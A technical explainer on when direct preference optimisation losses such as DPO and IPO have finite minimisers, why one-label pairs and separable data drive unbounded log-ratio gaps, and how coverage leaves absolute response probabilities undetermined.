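# When DPO-style preference losses have good minimisers, and when training on them degenerates

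## The losses, and what it means to minimise them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and similar losses followed.

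Theory and practice disagree about these losses, even within a single paper. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a policy with nearly the lowest loss is close to a desirable policy. The paper also reports training a summarisation model with DPO. The model's summaries improve for a while and then get drastically worse, while the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall towards zero. The paper's explanation is that DPO's loss flattens out once the model separates the two responses widely, and that nothing in the loss bounds the separation. Whether that explanation is enough depends partly on what "minimising the loss" means, because the phrase covers several things that can differ in practice.

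### From a reward to a loss on pairs

A language model, also called a policy, gives a probability π(y|x) to every response y to a prompt x. Preference training usually starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. (Where Rafailov and colleagues had no such model, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.) The likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is how many times more likely a response has become since preference training began. A preference pair consists of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose").

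To connect the labels with a reward, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a 50% preference, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it requires log-odds to add up. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, they must prefer A to C 94% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the log-odds around any triangle of responses must sum to zero. Raters can violate this condition even when their ranking is perfectly consistent.

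Ordinary RLHF first fits a reward function to the labels and then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

with the average taken over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

the log likelihood ratio averaged over what the trained policy itself would write. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The order matters: KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference policy's responses and can behave quite differently. The penalty holds the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from settling on a single high-reward answer. The parameter β sets the price of moving away.

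This objective has an exact solution. Write the reward as β log e^(r/β), fold it into the logarithm, and the objective for a given prompt becomes −β KL(π‖π_r) + β log Z(x), where

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence cannot go below zero, so the best policy is π_r itself. It is the reference policy reweighted by reward, and a small β makes the reweighting violent: at β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000.

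The formula is hard to use directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Now put the policy under training in place of the unknown optimum π_r, and define

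h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

This is the log-ratio gap, and βh is the margin. The predicted probability of the observed label is σ(βh), and maximising the likelihood of all the labels means minimising

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(βh)] = E[log(1 + e^(−βh))].

The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

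The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward function minimises its own loss. It does not establish anything about a policy that has not yet reached that optimum. The KL penalty appears in the DPO loss only through π_ref and the scale β, and no term of the loss measures KL(π‖π_ref) during training.

The cancellation of Z(x) also removed the absolute level of the probabilities from the loss. Suppose both responses start at probability 0.01. Training might raise the preferred one to 0.1 and lower the rejected one to 0.001, or it might lower the preferred one to 0.001 and the rejected one to 0.00001. In both cases h = log 100, so DPO's loss is the same.

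### One family of losses

Once the reward difference is written as a log-ratio gap, the loss need not be logistic. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats fitting a reward to pairs as binary classification, for which statisticians already have many convex losses. Any of these can be applied to βh to train on preferences. The main requirement is that the loss slope downwards at h = 0, so that training starts by moving the gap in the right direction. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) widens the family to any differentiable quasi-convex function, roughly one with at most one valley.

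Agarwal and colleagues add a second choice, the base policy μ against which the loss measures probabilities. Their general loss is

L(π) = E[ℓ(z)], where z = log[π(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)].

When μ = π_ref, z is the log-ratio gap h, and when μ = 1, the reference policy drops out and z is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The base μ need not sum to one, so the formula also covers variants that correct for length by multiplying π_ref by a factor that depends on the number of words. Some methods also add a likelihood term, which rewards the policy for keeping certain responses probable.

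| Method | Base μ | Loss ℓ(z) on one pair | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | π_ref | log(1 + e^(−βz)) | none |
| IPO | π_ref | (z − 1/(2β))² | none |
| SLiC, in the version of Tang and colleagues | π_ref | max(0, 1 − βz) | left out |
| SLiC, original form | 1 | max(0, δ − z) | likelihood term |
| CPO | 1 | log(1 + e^(−βz)) | likelihood of preferred responses |
| SimPO | 1 | log(1 + e^(γ − βz)), each log-probability divided by response length | none |

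*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPO, short for identity preference optimisation. IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward, which under Bradley–Terry amounts to the log-odds of winning, with the probability of winning. Its target is 1/(2β) because each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in the labelled order with a target gap of 1/β and once reversed with a target of 0. The sum (h − 1/β)² + h² equals 2(h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, so the combined target is the midpoint. Tang and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues in their experiments, write IPO as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β. The difference amounts to a relabelling of β, but it matters when comparing settings across papers.

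Tang and colleagues add a reference policy to SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) so that it matches the form of DPO and IPO, and they say that they leave out its supervised term. According to *3D-Properties* (2024), the original applies a hinge to raw log-probabilities and adds a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response. Agarwal and colleagues list that term as a cross-entropy with the reference policy. In both versions the added term depends on absolute probabilities, which the pairwise hinge does not, so a result about the hinge alone need not apply to SLiC as people run it.

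Tang and colleagues extend the equivalence with RLHF to their whole family of losses. They prove that a global minimiser of the policy loss is the KL-regularised optimum for a reward function that globally minimises the matching reward loss. The theorem assumes that a global minimiser of the policy loss exists.

### What counts as a minimum

A minimiser is a policy that attains the lowest value of a loss. Theorems and training runs often concern different losses. The population loss averages over all prompts, all pairs of responses and all the labels that raters might give. Wills and colleagues restate a standard result for a single pair that raters prefer one way with probability p. If the margin is unrestricted, the logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.8 that is log 4, or about 1.39. This margin is modest, but at β = 0.1, the value at which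 DPO did best for Agarwal and colleagues, it corresponds to a gap of almost 14 between the two responses' log-likelihood ratios, so the likelihood ratio of the preferred response is about a million times that of the rejected one.

A finite training dataset commonly has only one label per pair, so the observed preference is 100% whatever p is. More labels help slowly, since with p = 0.8, all three of three raters still choose the favourite about half the time. Azar and colleagues use this sort of case to argue that a preference can look certain in a dataset even when raters would not always agree on it.

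A policy that does well on the dataset may therefore have a population loss some way above the lowest. Agarwal and colleagues treat this excess as a statistical error that shrinks roughly like √(Bd/n), where n is the number of pairs, d the complexity of the policy class and B a bound on the loss. The loss is bounded because they assume that every gap lies between −R and R for some fixed R. Wills and colleagues separate the finite-sample error from two others that more data cannot remove. A model may be too small to represent the right scores, and the preferences may not fit any scores at all.

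The single-label pair also shows why a loss may have no minimiser. Its DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βh)), which is 0.69 at the start of training, when π = π_ref and the gap h is zero. The loss falls to 0.0067 at βh = 5 and 0.000045 at βh = 10. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so no policy with a finite gap is a minimiser. On the same pair, IPO's squared loss reaches its minimum at h = 1/(2β), and SLiC's hinge loss reaches its minimum at every gap beyond the corner. Policies with a small excess DPO loss can still be called near-minimisers, but on this pair they include policies with arbitrarily large gaps.

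How far a policy with a small excess loss can be from the minimiser depends on the loss's curvature, or second derivative. Near a minimiser with curvature c, an excess loss of ε allows a distance of roughly √(2ε/c). For the logistic loss as a function of the margin m, the curvature is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10. An excess loss of 0.00001 therefore allows the margin to differ from the minimiser by about 0.009 if the minimiser is at zero, and by about 0.7 if it is at 10. The squared loss has the same curvature at every margin.

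Getting the direction of a preference right is easier than getting its size right. Wills and colleagues define accuracy as how often a policy raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's, compared with the reference policy. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss, with no curvature constant in the bound. They also note that this accuracy is a weak goal, since both responses may lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction.

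Even tight control of the gaps on the responses in the data does not determine what the policy does on other responses. That depends on coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those that a given policy would produce. A simple measure is C, the largest ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the data's. If a desirable policy would give a tenth of its probability to an answer that makes up one in ten thousand of the sampled responses, C is at least 1,000. Agarwal and colleagues use a less strict version, in which C bounds the ratio of the average squared error on the desirable policy's responses to that on the data's. This C can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio when the model generalises from one response to similar ones.

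Then there is the place where training stops, which need not be near any minimiser. Each step of DPO moves the parameters along

β σ(−βh) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

averaged over pairs. The factor σ(−βh) is one half at the start and under 0.01 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute less and less. (Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.) The factor never reaches zero, however. On a dataset that a sufficiently flexible model can rank perfectly, the run ends because somebody ends it.

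Practitioners do stop training early, and Azar and colleagues count early stopping among the usual defences against overfitting. Agarwal and colleagues model a short run as a search over a smaller policy class, limited to policies within some distance of the starting parameters. This is reasonable, though many of the results they cite for it concern simpler problems such as least-squares regression. But as training continues, the class grows and the bound R on the gaps has to grow with it, so the theorem's guarantee may be informative at step 2,000 and uninformative by step 10,000.

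So the conflict between the theorem and the collapse splits into four questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another. Does a minimiser exist, or does the loss keep falling as the gaps grow without bound? Is it unique, given that policies with very different absolute probabilities can have the same loss? Is it desirable, meaning that the policy would write good responses, not just rank the sampled ones correctly? Does training reach it, or pass through better policies and end at a worse one?

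## Theory: when a finite minimiser exists

DPO's loss has no minimiser on a pair that raters have labelled once, and increasing β does not create one. The loss depends on the gap h only through βh, so for every positive β it keeps falling as h grows.

β does change the speed, in a slightly surprising way. Consider a policy that chooses between just two responses, with a free score (a logit) for each, and suppose that training takes very small gradient steps. The margin m = βh then grows at the rate 2β²σ(−m), which works out to

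m + e^m = 1 + 2β²t

after a training time t. At t = 1 the gap h has reached 0.8 if β = 1, but only 0.1 if β = 0.1. By t = 1,000 the order has reversed, and the gap is 7.6 for β = 1 and 29 for β = 0.1. In the long run h grows like (log t)/β, so a small β makes for a slow start and a more extreme policy later on.

### Unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at the optimal policy. Suppose that every rater prefers y to y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy, which reweights π_ref by e^(r/β), then gives y′ zero probability, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, moving all the probability to y adds only β log 2 to the KL penalty, which can't offset an infinite difference in reward.

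Their smallest example is a bandit, here a choice between two actions with no prompt. The reference policy is uniform, and the first action always wins. DPO pushes the probability of the first action to 100% whatever the regularisation strength. IPO's optimum gives that action a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), where τ is their symbol for β. That is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, so in IPO the parameter does control how far the policy moves from the reference.

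They also trained small policies on three actions with one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, DPO's policy had converged on A at every value of τ they tried, while IPO's still spread probability across the actions when τ was large. These policies have three parameters and generate no text, so the experiment confirms where training on the loss eventually leads, but doesn't show how close a language model gets to that point in a normal run.

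Ordinary RLHF should have the same problem, since its reward model also minimises a logistic loss. Azar and colleagues suggest that it often avoids the problem because the reward model underfits. The rewards that minimise the loss are infinite, but developers regularise the reward model, so the learned rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect on the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. This explanation is plausible, though the paper includes no experiment on it. Early stopping can partly substitute for this regularisation in DPO, because a run that ends at a margin of 5 corresponds to a reward model that ends at a reward difference of 5.

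More labels help only where raters disagree. Where all raters would choose the same response, the best margin is infinite even for the population loss, as Wills and colleagues note. Such pairs can be as ordinary as a right and a wrong answer to a sum. Even if raters favour a response 99% of the time rather than always, ten independent labels will all agree about 90% of the time.

### Split labels and label smoothing

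One dissenting label is enough to create a minimiser. Suppose that ten raters label a pair and nine of them choose the same response. The average loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^m),

which is lowest where σ(m) = 0.9, at m = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The loss there is 0.325, and it rises on both sides.

A finite minimiser can still be extreme. At β = 1, a margin of 2.2 is mild, since the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of 9. At β = 0.1, the gap has to be ten times the margin, so the odds must change by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. In a long response, the change per word can still be moderate. If it is spread evenly over one 50-word response, each word becomes about 1.55 times as likely. But the loss does not require an even spread, and for a short answer such a factor leaves almost no probability on the alternative.

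Label smoothing produces the same effect without a dissenting rater. The developer trains as if each label had a probability ε of being wrong, and minimises

(1 − ε) log(1 + e^(−m)) + ε log(1 + e^m).

With ε = 0.1 this is exactly the loss for the 9-to-1 split, and in general the best margin is log((1 − ε)/ε). Because log(1 + e^m) equals m + log(1 + e^(−m)), the smoothed loss is the ordinary loss plus εm. Each extra unit of margin adds ε through the second term but reduces the ordinary loss by less and less, so the smoothed loss rises once the margin passes its best value.

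*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) derives nearly the same loss. TPO is a version of DPO meant to withstand differences between the training data and the conditions of use. One of its components minimises the worst-case loss when an adversary may flip up to a share ρ of the label on each pair. Flipping raises the loss only when the margin is positive, so the worst case adds ρ times the margin to the loss for positive margins and nothing otherwise. The best margin is infinite at ρ = 0, log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for ρ between 0 and ½, and zero for ρ ≥ ½. For positive margins, the loss is identical to the label-smoothing loss.

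A small amount of smoothing still allows a large gap. At ρ = 0.01 the best margin is 4.6, which at β = 0.1 means a gap of 46. Holding the gap to 5 at β = 0.1 would take an ε of about 0.38, which treats the labels as only somewhat more reliable than coin tosses. Jian and Yang tried values of ρ from 0.005 to 0.05 on standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 77.6 without the penalty to 79.6 at ρ = 0.005, then fell to 77.5 at ρ = 0.01. The other five scores each changed by less than a point at ρ = 0.005. The runs lasted only one epoch (one pass through the data), so they offer little evidence on whether a finite target prevents a later collapse.

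### Ford's condition

With three or more responses to a prompt, a minimiser can exist even when raters labelled each pair only once. L. R. Ford Jr. found the exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957. (Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, also credit a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.) Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, restate the result for scores of the kind DPO uses. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. If every response has its own free score, a finite best fit exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. Equivalently, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group has at least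 one win over the other. The best fit is then unique up to adding the same constant to all the scores.

To see why, suppose that some group of responses has never lost to the rest. Adding t to every score in the group leaves score differences within the group and among the rest unchanged, but improves the fit to each win of the group over an outsider. The loss keeps falling as t grows, so no finite t minimises it. (If the two groups have never been compared, the loss does not change with t, and the fit is not unique.) In a strongly connected graph, a chain of wins leads from the lower-scored of any two responses to the higher-scored one. Moving their scores far apart makes at least one of those wins very improbable under the model. The loss on that win grows without limit as the gap widens, so the total loss has a minimum at finite scores.

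With the data A > B and B > C, no arrow leads back to A, so the condition fails. Scores of t, 0 and −t for A, B and C give a total loss of 2 log(1 + e^(−t)), which approaches zero as t grows but never reaches it, so there is no finite minimiser. Adding C > A makes the arrows form a loop, and the condition holds. The three score differences around the loop must sum to zero, so improving the fit to one comparison worsens it for another. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per comparison. In DPO, equal scores mean that the policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among A, B and C, so it has learned nothing from the comparisons.

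Most mixed cases lie in between, and Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort them out. Their rule is that the fitted probability of i beating j lies strictly between 0 and 1 when paths of wins run both ways between them. It is exactly 1 when a path runs only from i to j, and the data leave it open when there is no path at all. Suppose that A and B split ten comparisons 9 to 1, and that B beat C once. A and B settle at a finite difference of log 9, while C's score heads for minus infinity. The total loss meanwhile levels off at about 3.25, all of it from the disagreement over A and B. A training loss that has flattened well above zero is therefore no evidence that a minimiser exists. (Butler and Whelan remark that when a fitting program reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some of the estimates do not exist.)

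A typical preference dataset has one labelled pair per prompt, so each prompt's graph is a single arrow and Ford's condition fails for every prompt. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss determines little when the pairs are disjoint in this way. Azar and colleagues point out that with many possible responses and few labels, some responses will never win a comparison, and DPO will push their probability towards zero on the basis of perhaps one comparison.

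Satisfying the condition takes many more comparisons than that. Bong and Rinaldo prove that, once the comparisons carry enough information, the chance of a violation among d items is at most 2/√d. For 100 equally good responses to one prompt, comparing every pair once, which takes 4,950 comparisons, is enough for their theorem to guarantee that the condition holds at least 80% of the time. The true chance in this example is far higher, but more comparisons are needed as the responses differ more in quality, because poor responses then seldom beat good ones.

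### Shared parameters

Ford's condition applies when every response has its own score, but a language model uses the same parameters to score all of them. The simplest model with shared parameters is logistic regression, where a pair's margin is the inner product of its feature vector with a weight vector w. There is no finite minimiser if some w ranks at least one pair correctly and none wrongly, even if it leaves other pairs tied. The data are called separable when some w ranks every pair correctly. Butler and Whelan obtain their rule for the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of this theory.

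Sharing parameters across prompts can restore a finite minimiser. Suppose a policy can adjust only how strongly it favours longer responses, and the data has ten prompts with one labelled pair each. In each pair, one response is 20 words longer than the other, and the longer one wins in nine of the ten. No pair has conflicting labels, but the loss is the same as for a single pair with ten labels split 9 to 1, so the best margin is again log 9.

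A model with enough parameters may again have no finite minimiser. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, which is possible once the model has at least as many parameters as there are pairs, some w gives every pair a margin of 1, whatever the labels are. Doubling w doubles every margin, so the loss keeps falling as w is scaled up and has no minimum. Language models have far more parameters than their preference datasets have pairs, so the data are likely to be separable unless the same pair has conflicting labels or the model cannot tell two pairs apart.

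### Where the parameters go when there is no minimiser

Even without a minimiser, gradient descent on separable data heads in a definite direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for a linear model and a sufficiently small fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the max-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a weight vector of given length. The reason lies in the tail of the logistic loss. An example's pull on the weights shrinks like e^(−m) as its margin m grows, so late in training only the examples with the smallest margins still matter.

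The loss falls like 1/t, so between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 it drops roughly a thousandfold, while the weight vector only about doubles in length. For a classifier this growth is mostly harmless, because only the direction of w decides which side of the boundary an example falls on. Soudry and colleagues use the result to explain why long training can keep improving a classifier whose training error is already zero. For a policy, however, the length of w also determines the probabilities of its responses. Doubling w doubles every gap h and squares the factor by which the odds change.

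Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, carry the theorem over to DPO. They replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting parameters, a standard device known as the neural tangent kernel. If training starts at the reference policy, the margin of pair i becomes the inner product of the parameter change Δθ with

Φ_i = β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

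where the gradients are those at the start. DPO is then ordinary logistic regression on the vectors Φ_i, and the direction of Δθ converges to the max-margin direction. That direction is a combination of the Φ_i of a limited set of "support pairs", which are the hardest to separate.

The result needs three assumptions: some parameter change must rank every pair correctly, training must follow gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), and the linear approximation must hold throughout. The last is the hardest to accept, because the approximation is good near the starting parameters and the theorem describes a limit in which the parameters move infinitely far from them. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout a large model's training.

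Their experiments on real networks agree with the predicted concentration on a few pairs. They added up the weight σ(−m) that each of 1,000 pairs received during training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of pairs had received 12% of the total weight after one epoch and 52% after three. GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model, took 1,000 epochs to reach 40%. This is weaker support than it looks, because the logistic loss shifts weight towards badly ranked pairs whether or not the parameters approach a max-margin direction.

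The direction in which the weights grow also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a relative of it, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam on the full dataset approaches a different max-margin direction, one that limits the largest single weight instead of the overall length of the vector. With one example per step on random Gaussian data, Adam took a third direction, closer to that of gradient descent. So we can't yet predict from theory which direction a real DPO run would take. We can more safely predict that the weights will grow, because on separable data no finite weight vector can bring the logistic loss to zero.

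### The finite target of the squared loss

IPO applies a squared loss to the same gap h, and a parabola has a lowest point. If a share p of the labels favours one response, the best gap is

h = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

With τ = 0.1, IPO's loss pulls the gap towards 5 for each label in favour of the response and towards −5 for each label against it. The best gap is the average of these values, which is 5 for unanimous labels and 4 for a 9-to-1 split. Moving from the 9-to-1 split to unanimous labels therefore raises IPO's best gap by a quarter, whereas DPO's goes from finite to infinite.

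| Labels for and against | Best gap h, DPO with β = 1 | Best gap h, DPO with β = 0.1 | Best gap h, IPO with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 8 to 2 | 1.4 | 14 | 3 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 22 | 4 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
| unanimous | no finite value | no finite value | 5 |

IPO also doesn't need a condition like Ford's on who has beaten whom. Azar and colleagues prove that its population loss has exactly one minimiser, provided that the comparisons cover the same responses as the reference policy and that the policy can set each probability freely. This holds because the loss is quadratic in the logits and stays constant only along the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged.

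In the three-action dataset from their experiment, A beats B and C, and B beats C. DPO has no minimiser on these data at any β, but IPO does. IPO's targets conflict. At τ = 0.1, for example, A cannot lead B by 5 and B lead C by 5 while A leads C by only 5, so the minimiser is a least-squares compromise. With a uniform reference policy, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3.4% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

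IPO's target can be finite but still large. At τ = 0.01, its target for a unanimous pair is 50, more than twice the gap that minimises DPO's loss for a 9-to-1 split at β = 0.1. The target also doesn't fix either response's probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the two.

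## Theory: what a minimiser leaves undetermined

IPO's squared loss sets a finite target for the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each labelled pair, but this doesn't determine either probability. DPO's loss can also leave them undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. Ten raters compare A with B, nine of them prefer A, and nobody looks at C. DPO's loss is then lowest when A is nine times as likely as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.20 meets this condition, and so does one that gives them 0.009, 0.001 and 0.99. Both have the lowest possible loss, 0.325, but the first usually writes A, which most raters preferred, while the second almost always writes C, which no rater has seen.

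This happens without a runaway gap. A and B have each beaten the other at least once, so by Ford's condition their best gap is finite, and it is only log 9. Switching to IPO changes the best ratio of A to B but still leaves C's probability undetermined. More curvature doesn't help either, because it makes the loss rise faster when the gap between A and B moves away from its best value, and moving probability from A and B to C in proportion to their probabilities doesn't change that gap.

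The two policies can't both be optimal under RLHF, because its reward model gives C a score. If B's reward is 0 and A's is log 9, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 9 : 1 : e^r, where r is the reward of C. The policy with 0.20 on C is optimal if r is about 0.9, and the policy with 0.99 on C is optimal if r is about 6.9. Each of DPO's minimisers is therefore optimal for some reward of C, and the labels contain no information about C's true reward. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination, and its method, PRO, counters it with a regulariser that covers all responses.

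### The rescaling lemma

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general rule. Let π minimise DPO's loss, and let S be the set of responses that can appear in the data for a prompt x. Choose any positive factor φ(x) for which φ(x)π(S|x) is less than 1, and define a new policy by

π′(y|x) = φ(x) π(y|x) for every y in S,

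with the remaining probability spread over the responses outside S in any way at all. Then π′ is also a minimiser. The proof is one line: both responses in every compared pair pick up the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. In the example with A, B and C, φ = 1/80 turns the first policy into the second.

The factor can differ from prompt to prompt. By the same argument, if the compared responses to one prompt fall into groups with no comparisons between them, each group can have its own factor. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, which constrains a single ratio, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens.

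The freedom disappears if S contains every response. IPO's population loss then has a single minimiser, as Azar and colleagues proved, and Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write it as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(w(y)/τ),

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. They give a parallel result for DPO. They assume that every response can enter a comparison expressly to avoid problems of identifiability, but this is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose that C makes up one in 10,000 sampled responses, that A and B share the rest equally, and that raters consider C exactly as good as B. DPO's population loss now has one minimiser, with proportions 9 : 1 : 1. But the policy that puts 0.99 on C has a loss only about 0.0007 higher, since so few comparisons involve C. And a dataset of 1,000 pairs has an 82%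 chance of not containing C at all, in which case the training loss is as underdetermined as before.

### Pairs that share no responses

The two kinds of trouble, endless gaps and free absolute probabilities, combine when raters label each pair once. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a dataset of n pairs in which no response appears twice, and a policy with one free parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 is that at every global minimiser of DPO's loss, for any β > 0, the quantity

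[π(y_w) π_ref(y_l)] / [π(y_l) π_ref(y_w)]

is infinite for every pair. Because the pairs have no response in common, the policy can set each margin without affecting the others, so each behaves like the margin of a single pair labelled once.

Corollary 1 identifies these policies. If the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a ratio is infinite exactly when π(y_l) = 0 and π(y_w) > 0. So a policy is a global minimiser exactly when it gives no probability to any rejected response and some probability, however small, to each preferred one. A softmax with finite parameters never outputs an exact zero, so training can approach these minimisers but not reach them. Some minimisers put nearly all their probability on responses that appear nowhere in the dataset.

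Before that limit, a useless policy can have a much lower loss than a useful one. Suppose β = 0.1 and the two responses in a single pair start with equal probabilities. A policy that then gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.09 has a loss of 0.58. The loss is only 0.22 if the policy instead gives them probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion.

Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is closer to practice than it might seem, since labels are few and models are large. That is a fair defence of assuming disjoint pairs. Assuming a free parameter for each response is harder to defend, because it rules out generalisation between similar responses, and language models do generalise. Sharing parameters can remove the freedom that the corollary relies on, which may help or hurt.

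### Coverage, and a comparison with RLHF

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that a related failure can occur without unanimous raters or infinite rewards. They score a policy π by J(π), the RLHF objective with the raters' true reward in place of a learned one. They assume that this reward is bounded, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the compared responses come from the reference policy.

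Two notions of coverage organise their results. Global coverage means that some constant C_glo satisfies

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy in the class, every prompt and every response. If the class contains all policies, C_glo is one divided by the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. For a language model this is finite but astronomically large: a 50-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.001 has probability 10^−150. Local coverage asks for the same bound only from policies with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε. The local constant, C_ε, is never larger than C_glo and may be much smaller. It can still be big, because a KL divergence averages the log ratios and a small probability can hide a large one. Within a KL divergence of 1, a policy can raise a response to a probability of 10% by making it 22,000 times as likely.

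A DPO policy implies a reward for each response, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a constant for the prompt. In their counterexample, Song and colleagues assume that this implied reward is accurate on the reference policy's own responses, with an average squared error of at most ε_DPO. They point out that this assumption is stronger than pairwise labels can justify, because such labels don't determine the constant for each prompt. They show that if the reference policy gives some response zero probability, a policy can satisfy the assumption and still have J(π) = −∞.

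The construction needs three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of ½ each and C zero. With β = 1 and true rewards of log 1.8 for A and log 0.2 for B, the optimal policy gives A 0.9, B 0.1 and C zero. If the implied rewards of A and B are each lowered by 0.01, their probabilities fall to about 0.891 and 0.099, and the squared error is only 0.0001. The remaining probability, about 0.01, must go to C. C's likelihood ratio is then about 0.01 divided by zero, so the reverse KL is infinite.

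Lowering both rewards by δ moves a fraction 1 − e^(−δ/β) of the probability to C, which is more when β is smaller. At β = 0.1, an error of δ = 0.01 moves about 10% of the probability, and an error of δ = 0.5 moves more than 99%.

The same thing happens with IPO, even for a policy that minimises the population loss exactly. At τ = 0.1 and a 9-to-1 preference, that loss is lowest when A is about 55 times as likely as B. Any policy with this ratio is a minimiser, whatever it gives to C, and as soon as it gives C anything the reverse KL is infinite. (Song and colleagues put the best log ratio at p/β, not (2p − 1)/(2β), but the argument works for either value.)

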